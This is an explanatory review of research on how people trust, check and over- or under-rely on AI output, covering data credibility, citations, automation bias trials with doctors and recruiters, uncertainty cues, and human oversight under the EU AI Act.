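Many AI systems that classify images learn from examples that people have labelled, so wrong labels teach them wrong answers. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a website for "Emotion Reader", a fictional AI that identifies emotions in photos of faces. The experiment varied three things:

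- Labelling quality: participants saw a sample of labelled training photos in which either every label was right or half were wrong.
- Labelling source: participants watched a video of an online worker labelling photos, saw a labelling tool they couldn't use, had the option of labelling some photos themselves, or had to label them.
- AI performance: participants saw no results, four correct results, or four results in which the AI read both White faces correctly and both Black faces wrongly.

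Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. Who had done the labelling made no detectable difference. Chen and Sundar suggest that the difference in quality was so obvious that nothing else could affect the ratings.

Participants then rated their cognitive trust, affective trust (here, an emotional bond with the system) and behavioural trust (willingness to act on its judgments). The table shows the estimated gain in each from accurate labels making the data more credible, for people who had watched the online worker.

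| Gain in trust (seven-point scales) | No results shown | Four correct results | Black faces wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Affective | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Behavioural | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.39 |

Seeing racially biased results removed nearly all of the gain in cognitive trust from finding the data credible. Among people who found the data highly credible, estimated cognitive trust was 5.62 when they saw no results and 3.66 when they saw biased ones. Among people who found the data least credible, the estimates were similar, at 3.37 and 3.53.

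Credible data still raised affective and behavioural trust after people saw the bias, which Chen and Sundar interpret as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other information. But across the whole experiment, affective trust averaged 2.59 and behavioural trust 3.06, both below the scale's midpoint of 4, so many of these people may only have been less unwilling to use the system. The experiment also measured behavioural trust with a questionnaire, and nobody had to act on the AI's output.

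Most of these reactions were sensible. Accurate labels are a good reason to expect better results, and seeing the results is a good reason to revise that expectation. Chen and Sundar advise designers to advertise the credibility of training data as well as performance figures such as accuracy. Their results are a reason for caution, because data quality affected trust most when people had seen none of the system's work. The broadband company's sales manager would be in that position if shown a "verified data" mark but no record of past predictions.

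### Data quality tags

Well before current AI, researchers tested data quality tags, which are reliability ratings attached to the figures a decision-maker sees. Participants chose between options using a database, without AI advice. These experiments show whether people use information about data quality, but not how they would treat an AI's answer based on that data.

Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999), in *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, gave people data with no quality tags, tags with a two-level rating or tags with a rating on a numerical scale. When the options differed clearly, tags changed which one the group preferred without reducing agreement among its members. Shanks (2001), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, found that tags changed decisions when people compared options on one feature at a time, starting with the most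 important, but not when they added up scores for all the features.

Experienced people also used data quality tags more. In Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, professionals used them more than novices did. Fisher and colleagues recommend tags for managers who lack experience in the field, since such managers can't tell from their own knowledge which figures to doubt. But tags may do little for complete beginners, who also need that help.

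In *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, Price and Shanks (2011) tried to settle the disagreements with clearer tags. They first interviewed nine decision-makers, one of whom would not trust a tag without knowing how it was calculated. They then asked 62 postgraduates to choose a flat to rent from a list of 100. About half of them saw traffic-light ratings for the accuracy of each type of information, with commuting time rated red. They designed the list so that one flat looked best to anyone who believed the commuting times and less attractive to anyone who doubted them.

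| | Adding up scores, no tags | Adding up scores, tags | One feature at a time, no tags | One feature at a time, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Chose the most popular flat | 80% | 50% | 50% | 35% |

The same flat was most popular with and without tags, and Price and Shanks found no statistically significant change in choices or agreement. But each group had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With tags, a smaller share of people chose the most popular flat, whichever way they compared the options. Those who compared one feature at a time also chose eight different flats instead of three, so the tags may have changed people's choices in different ways.

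The tags also took time to consider. People who added up scores took 54% longer with tags. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but Shanks and Tansley had found a similar delay in an earlier experiment. People who compared one feature at a time took 22% longer, which could have been due to chance.

Only two of the 33 people who saw the red light ignored commuting time because the data was poor quality. Others said commuting time was too important to leave out, that any errors were probably small, or that they could check when they visited the flat. In a follow-up study, 13 people thought aloud while choosing. Two repeatedly said they shouldn't consider commuting time, but used it anyway.

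Using a doubtful figure can be reasonable when there is nothing better. The red light applied to commuting times in general, so it couldn't show which flats' times were wrong or by how much. The sales manager would learn from a similar tag that cancellation dates are unreliable, but not which of the forty names to doubt.

*Enhancing decision-making with data quality metadata* (2021) states that earlier research found that quality information improves decisions but overloads people. The flat-hunting experiment gives some support to the finding about overload, but it can't test whether quality information improves decisions because there was no correct choice of flat.

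### Citations that don't support the answer

AI search tools often add links to their answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how these links affect trust by showing 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. The wording of each answer was the same for everyone, but only some participants saw links.

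Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Both effects are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis overstates their certainty because it treats one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. A stricter test, which reshuffled people among the groups, gave p = 0.03 for trust and p = 0.04 for sharing.

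In three of the answers each participant saw, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which could have been chance. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid, but their experiment suggests only that people tend not to react to one bad link in an answer. It also doesn't show that people trusted false answers, because the text was the same with either link.

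Google's own answer about fighting inflation mistakenly included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still raised trust in this answer, even though the article's title should have been enough to reveal the mistake. It was one of only three answers where the increase was statistically significant.

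A general statement about good sources had no such effect. Another group read Google's explanation that its AI draws on "high-quality web results" and that human raters help evaluate it. The explanation also listed limitations, including bias and misinterpretation. Trust fell by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or irrelevant ones taken at random from other participants' questions.

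Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for most of the increase. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The abstract states that even random citations significantly increased trust, but the study doesn't report a test of that for all answers. The only direct comparison it reports is for answers whose random citations people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

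### How often people check

In the same experiment, participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of participants did it at least once. Participants who had five citations were more likely to check at least once than those who had one (58% versus 25%). The share of answers that people checked properly was probably even lower, because a web address can show that a page is irrelevant but not whether a relevant page supports the answer.

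These checks can't explain why people trusted random citations less than relevant ones. If people checked only about one answer in ten, each check would have to lower trust by nearly three points to produce the average difference of 0.27. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, which is too high for a drop that large. Some of the difference may be chance, since Ding and colleagues also treat one person's ratings as independent of each other.

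Li and Aral recorded how many times people clicked on each page, but not what they clicked. Links added 0.33 clicks per answer. If every extra click opened a link, people opened about one link for every three answers. Participants spent the most time on the first answer, but those who found a bad link in it did not trust it any less.

Both experiments used paid volunteers who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. People may check more when an error would harm them, or less when they have a deadline.

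Many real conversations with AI include no link to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which an AI made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. The AI invoked research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but gave a written web address in only 1.33%. Users may have seen more links, because some platforms show sources separately from the text and the saved records don't always keep them.

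*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a citation doesn't guarantee that the cited document influenced the AI's statement. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the cited pages could not have influenced the answers, because the researchers generated each answer first and then searched for pages to match it. Such pages can still help users check an answer, but they don't show whether the AI used governed data.

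### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A link to a source can reassure users and lead them to check the answer, and a calculation can separate these two effects. Suppose a user checks a random share c of answers, and each check reveals whether the answer is right. The user can't tell which of the remaining answers are right and accepts a share a of them.

- Share of right answers accepted: c + (1 − c)a
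- Share of wrong answers accepted: (1 − c)a

The two differ by c, the share of answers the user checks. The links help the user tell right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that the user checks, no matter how reassuring the links are.

Suppose the user accepts 70% of answers when there are no links, and links raise this to 80% for answers the user doesn't check. (The increase is illustrative and probably much larger than the small effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment would produce.)

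| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 70% | 70% |
| Links, none checked | 80% | 80% |
| Links, 10% checked | 82% | 72% |
| Links, 30% checked | 86% | 56% |

If users check 10% of answers, close to the rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment, links mostly lead them to accept more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. If they check 30%, links lead them to accept substantially fewer wrong answers.

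Real checks are less reliable than this, but people may choose which answers to check better than at random. Ding and colleagues found that people were more likely to check answers they trusted less. If those doubts are justified, checking 10% of answers will catch more than 10% of the errors. Biswas and Lin cite experimental work suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers.

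Information about quality can also help when people don't check an answer, if it differs between right and wrong answers. Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting, with green for statements that online sources supported and orange for statements they contradicted. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, and trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. People therefore paid attention to the warnings, but they rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the statements that deserved it. People who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each page than those who didn't, which suggests that the colours didn't encourage closer reading.

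A single rating for all of a company's data applies equally to right and wrong answers. It may help a buyer choose between AI systems, but after that it can only make staff more or less willing to accept everything the chosen system produces.

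## Trials with wrong AI output and with measures that make people check

Professionals should be better than most people at catching an AI's mistakes because they can check its answers against their own knowledge. Researchers test this by giving professionals advice with planted errors and counting how often they make mistakes.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three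 of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but the groups' advice differed in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 points in the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

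The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that wrong advice made doctors less accurate than no advice. Suppose doctors working alone would get 70% of these cases right, correct advice raises that to 90%, and they ignore wrong advice. The group given wrong advice in three of its six cases would then average 80%, 10 points below the other group, without any automation bias.

An earlier trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy. Clinicians had to work out why hospital patients had acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time alone, but only 61.7% of the time when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Adding explanations of those predictions raised accuracy to 63.9%, an improvement that was not statistically significant, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports.

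Neither trial shows how much harm wrong advice does in practice, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial's second group contained errors. When errors are rare, doctors may be less alert to them, but they also have fewer to catch.

### Laypeople, students and experienced doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

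In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without AI.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
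|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, people who saw them gained the most overall, although the differences in the last column were not statistically significant. On these figures, a written explanation does more good than harm, compared with no explanation, if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes people would react the same way to an AI with a different error rate.

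In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But their accuracy without AI was already so low that it had little room to fall, and a doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would be no less accurate.

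A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Xu and colleagues also classed participants as "deferential" if all their correct answers were on images that the AI got right, and more students than doctors were deferential. But this measure partly reflects lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have a 78% chance of answering incorrectly on both of two images that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. This may also partly explain why deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

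### Consultants at the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on business users, which dates from 2023 and included 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks of similar difficulty that it does badly.

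On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that contained an important clue. Of those without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it and also received an introduction to prompting.

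Graders rated the AI users' written recommendations as higher in quality even when the conclusion was wrong. A manager who read one of these reports would have had little reason to doubt it. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and a current model may well solve the brand problem. The result is still relevant because consultants couldn't tell which tasks were within the model's abilities, although both kinds of task came from their own field.

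### Recruiters who put in less effort

A better AI may give people less reason to examine its output. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data on people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters got their usual hourly pay plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

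Some recruiters had no AI. The others each had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They practised on 12 applications and learned the right answer each time, then judged 32 without feedback. Compared with recruiters who had the 75% AI, those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application, opened fewer sections of it and followed the AI's recommendations more often.

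Dell’Acqua had predicted this with a model similar to the act-or-check calculation. In the model, people who make an effort always find the right answer, but they do so only when the AI leaves enough doubt. Suppose they make the effort when the chance of error is above 10%. A better AI can then lead to worse decisions, because people will check a recommendation that is 88% likely to be right and end up right every time, but accept one that is 92% likely to be right and be right only 92% of the time.

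The effect on real decisions was much smaller. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated these accuracy rates from Dell’Acqua's regressions:

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The groups differed significantly only on a ten-point measure that also accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision. Dell'Acqua found that both imperfect AIs improved average performance, contrary to Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with none.

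Collins draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Dell'Acqua. If recruiters with the better AI had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. They put in less effort, but under-reliance reduced their accuracy more than inattention did. Effort reveals the right answer in the model, but it could not do so for these recruiters, since those without AI were right only 72% of the time.

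Experienced recruiters were more inclined than inexperienced ones to use their own judgment. This helped them do better than the inexperienced recruiters with the less accurate AI, but they did worse with the more accurate AI and the perfect one.

Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The groups' effort might therefore have differed because of the wording rather than the accuracy figures. If so, a company could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

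### The cost of rejecting good advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI that performs better than they do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

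The gap has since grown in some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

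The study did not measure reliance, so it can't show how often doctors would accept the system's diagnoses. But it does show how much accuracy they could lose by rejecting them. If a doctor saw the system's diagnosis for each of the hard cases but kept their own in one case out of five, with no idea which was right, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 74%. To do better than the system, the doctor would have to override it mainly when it is wrong.

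The size of the gap in real hospitals is less certain. Park Jeong-min (2026), on the South Korean news site iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has planned a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

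A measure that simply makes people more sceptical would therefore do harm wherever the AI is much better than they are. To help overall, a measure has to make people reject wrong advice in more cases than it makes them reject good advice.

### Making people answer first

Companies can try to change how people use AI output without changing what they believe about it. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such measures improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

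In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision to make people think. In the three versions they tried, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, waited for it to appear, or saw it only if they asked. According to the summary by Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025), cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. A company that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably drop those versions.

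Xu and colleagues tested whether laypeople and doctors did better when they answered before seeing the AI's advice or after. Half the participants answered alone and then saw the advice. The other half saw the advice first, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. Among doctors who saw written explanations, it also raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. The increase among laypeople averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

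However, final accuracy was about the same in both orders. This suggests that answering first reduced over-reliance but also made people slower to accept correct advice, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Answering first would probably help more with an AI that is wrong more often.

The measure also takes extra time, because people have to do the task unaided before the AI can help. The broadband company's sales manager would have to pick fifteen customers to call before opening the assistant's list. The AI might then improve the choice but could not save the time spent making it. A company could limit this extra time by asking people to answer before seeing the AI's output only in important decisions or in a random sample of cases.

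Writing is harder to protect in this way, because people can combine two answers instead of choosing between them. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people reply to employees' questions using a source document and suggestions from a language model, some of which contained invented information. The measures to make people check included highlighting, reading the document first, and writing a reply before seeing the AI's.

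These measures improved the overall quality of replies but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented information. Some people wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other. They passed on the error despite having done the checking that the measures were meant to prompt.

### Showing uncertainty

Showing an AI's confidence in each answer can also help people see which answers to doubt. Ma and colleagues note that this has not always improved decisions in earlier experiments. One reason they give is that people also weigh their confidence in themselves.

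How an AI words its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues gave 404 people AI answers to medical questions. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. This reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. First-person doubt takes almost no time to read, but it helps only if the AI expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

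In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors trained in AI to diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from the judgments of three other language models, shown as a number with a traffic light.

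Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here that a simple cue can improve professionals' final decisions. Because the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors. The trial can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the case ratings. The ratings are the more likely cause, because only they could help a doctor tell one recommendation from another.

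The ratings may work less well when errors are rare. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If only 5% of recommendations are wrong, that share falls to 30%. Doctors who find that most warnings are false may start to ignore them, and those who obey every warning will reject many correct recommendations. Investigating a false alarm can also take much longer than reading the rating.

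### Accountability and training

Making people answer for their accuracy can lead them to check more, though the checks take time. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who monitored a simulated flight using an automated aid. Students who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Those who had to account for other things, such as responding quickly, did not show this improvement. By the same logic, a sales manager whose company tracks the number of calls has little extra reason to check the names.

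In an earlier flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), however, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no detectable difference. Pilots who already felt more accountable checked more and made fewer errors. A company may therefore gain little from telling professionals who already take responsibility for their work that they will be held accountable.

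These studies are old, and they measured reliance on faulty automation more than rejection of good advice. Accountability could make staff reject good advice more often if their company blames them for following a wrong recommendation but not for ignoring a right one. It could make them follow the system more often if they can defend any mistake by pointing out that they did what it recommended.

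These trials give little evidence that training reduces over-reliance. The doctors in the 2025 trial still lost accuracy after 20 hours of training, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. Consultants who received a short introduction to prompting gave more wrong answers on the task that GPT-4 got wrong. The introduction taught them how to use the tool, which may have made them more willing to use it.

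Training people about automation bias worked somewhat better in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues. Trained participants were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the system, but no better at noticing a problem it had failed to report. Checking the answers an AI gives is a different skill from noticing what it has left out, so a manager could check all forty names and still not notice that a customer is missing from the list.

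Training can also help people judge their own accuracy. Ma and colleagues tried three methods: asking people to argue against their own answer, asking them to treat it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Arguing against oneself and feedback both made self-confidence more accurate, but the former took more mental effort and people liked it less. Better self-judgment reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance, so it suits settings where staff reject too much good advice, as the recruiters did. An assistant that adapts to each user's trust is meant to reduce both errors.

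### Requiring a person to review

Many companies require a person to approve AI output before anyone acts on it. The effect on accuracy depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

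The recruiters fit this pattern. Their decisions were about as accurate as the AI's own when the AI was 75% accurate, but more than ten points less accurate when it was 85% accurate. A company that required their review would have paid for their time without getting better decisions, and with the more accurate AI it would have got worse ones.

Review has purposes besides accuracy. A reviewer may have information the AI lacks, consider an applicant's objections or take legal responsibility for the result. Review can also focus on rare errors that do serious harm but are hard to see in an average accuracy rate. A company that wants these benefits could send reviewers certain cases, such as those with missing records or unusual consequences, and leave the rest to the AI.

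A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, two-person crews missed problems the automation didn't report, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of an AI's errors. Both will miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but close to 30% if the same persuasive output misleads them both. Showing the second reviewer the case without the AI's answer should make their mistakes more independent, though it takes longer.

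### What EU law asks of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants. The broadband company's list of customers who may leave would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

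- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of failure
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

At least two competent people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters, given the results for crews that worked together. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

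These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

The trials support some of these requirements more than others. Overseers need the power to override an output in order to correct errors, but the recruiters had that power and often overrode correct recommendations. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors overseers must catch and no maximum share of correct outputs they may reject. Two companies could follow the same procedure and get very different results.

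### Whether oversight gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable. This gives a "false sense of security" and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

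A promise of human review can raise trust in an AI system whether or not the reviewers catch any errors. Suppose an agency would reject a system that makes 100 harmful errors in every thousand decisions, but approves it because staff will review every decision. If the reviewers catch 30 of those errors, the public faces 70 that it would have avoided had the agency rejected the system. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

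This argument is strongest when the promise of oversight decides whether an organisation adopts a system. If the organisation would have used the system anyway, adding a reviewer who catches 30 errors and rejects few correct outputs is an improvement. Green's evidence comes from government, where people affected by a decision often can't go elsewhere, so it may apply less to a business that loses money when its AI is wrong.

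One reply is that poor oversight is a design problem. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose that effective overseers need four things: the power to change what happens, enough access to relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no access to the records lacks information, and an exhausted one may lack self-control. An employer can fix both problems by allowing more time, giving access to the records and shortening shifts.

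Organisations can also test whether oversight works by adding outputs with known errors to a reviewer's normal work. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A company would count how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. If one output in fifty contains a planted error, that takes 5,000 outputs. The company must remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, and the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

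Green and those who want to improve human oversight agree that it needs testing. Green's 2022 paper proposes that, before adopting a system, an agency show that the system is appropriate and that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both findings to public review. The two sides differ more on what should happen before the results are in. Green would make the agency wait, while a rule that only requires a human reviewer lets it adopt the system in the meantime.

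## Records of how people use AI at work and in conversation

Logs of conversations, coding sessions and code reviews record what people do with AI in their own work, whereas participants in a trial know they are being studied. But users were not asked how much they trusted the AI in any of the studies based on these logs.

### Questioning an AI's answers

Biswas and Lin, who found that AI answers often invoke authorities without linking to them, also studied how users reply. They paired 489,283 AI answers with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and from WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the replies into four groups:

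- The user asks for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- The user disputes the answer or offers a correction.
- The user carries on without doing either.
- The exchange contains no checkable claim that the user engages with.

Biswas and Lin call it scrutiny when users ask or dispute. Leaving out the last group, users did so in 28.7% of 368,644 exchanges and carried on in the other 71.3%. A human reviewer agreed with the model's label on 89% of a sample of requests and 92% of a sample of disputes, but nobody measured how many requests or disputes the model missed.

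Biswas and Lin then compared the answers that came before each kind of reply. In the table, 1.10 means there were 10% more requests per reply that carried on when the answer had that feature, after adjusting for things like topic and length.

| Feature of the AI's answer | User asks for support | User disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggests that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |
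| Refuses a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |

Users scrutinised answers with web addresses more than answers without them. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which links slightly raised trust, but a user who has just demanded a source is more likely to get a link, and may still be sceptical after seeing it. The figures for web addresses also come from a less detailed adjustment, because so few answers contained one.

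The wording of an answer predicted the reply poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the answer's features scored 0.551, while the conversation's opening topic, its purpose and how far it had progressed scored 0.592. Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. That group included 14.0% of technical help conversations and 5.2% of writing conversations.

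Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of that gap arose because users question answers more throughout some conversations than others. Within a single conversation, the estimated effect of questioning one answer on the likelihood of questioning the next ranged from a decrease of 2.9 points to an increase of 7.6, depending on the method.

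### What people do after the conversation

Scrutiny in this sense is weaker than checking an answer against evidence. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that may have made the mistake. The records don't include clicks or anything else outside the chat, so they don't show whether a user who carries on opened a source in another window, asked a colleague or decided to ignore the answer.

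They also leave out any answer that got no reply, which usually includes the last one in a conversation. If the broadband company's sales manager copied the forty names into a call list and closed the window, the data would not include the most important decision. The record would be the same if the manager had read the list and dismissed it.

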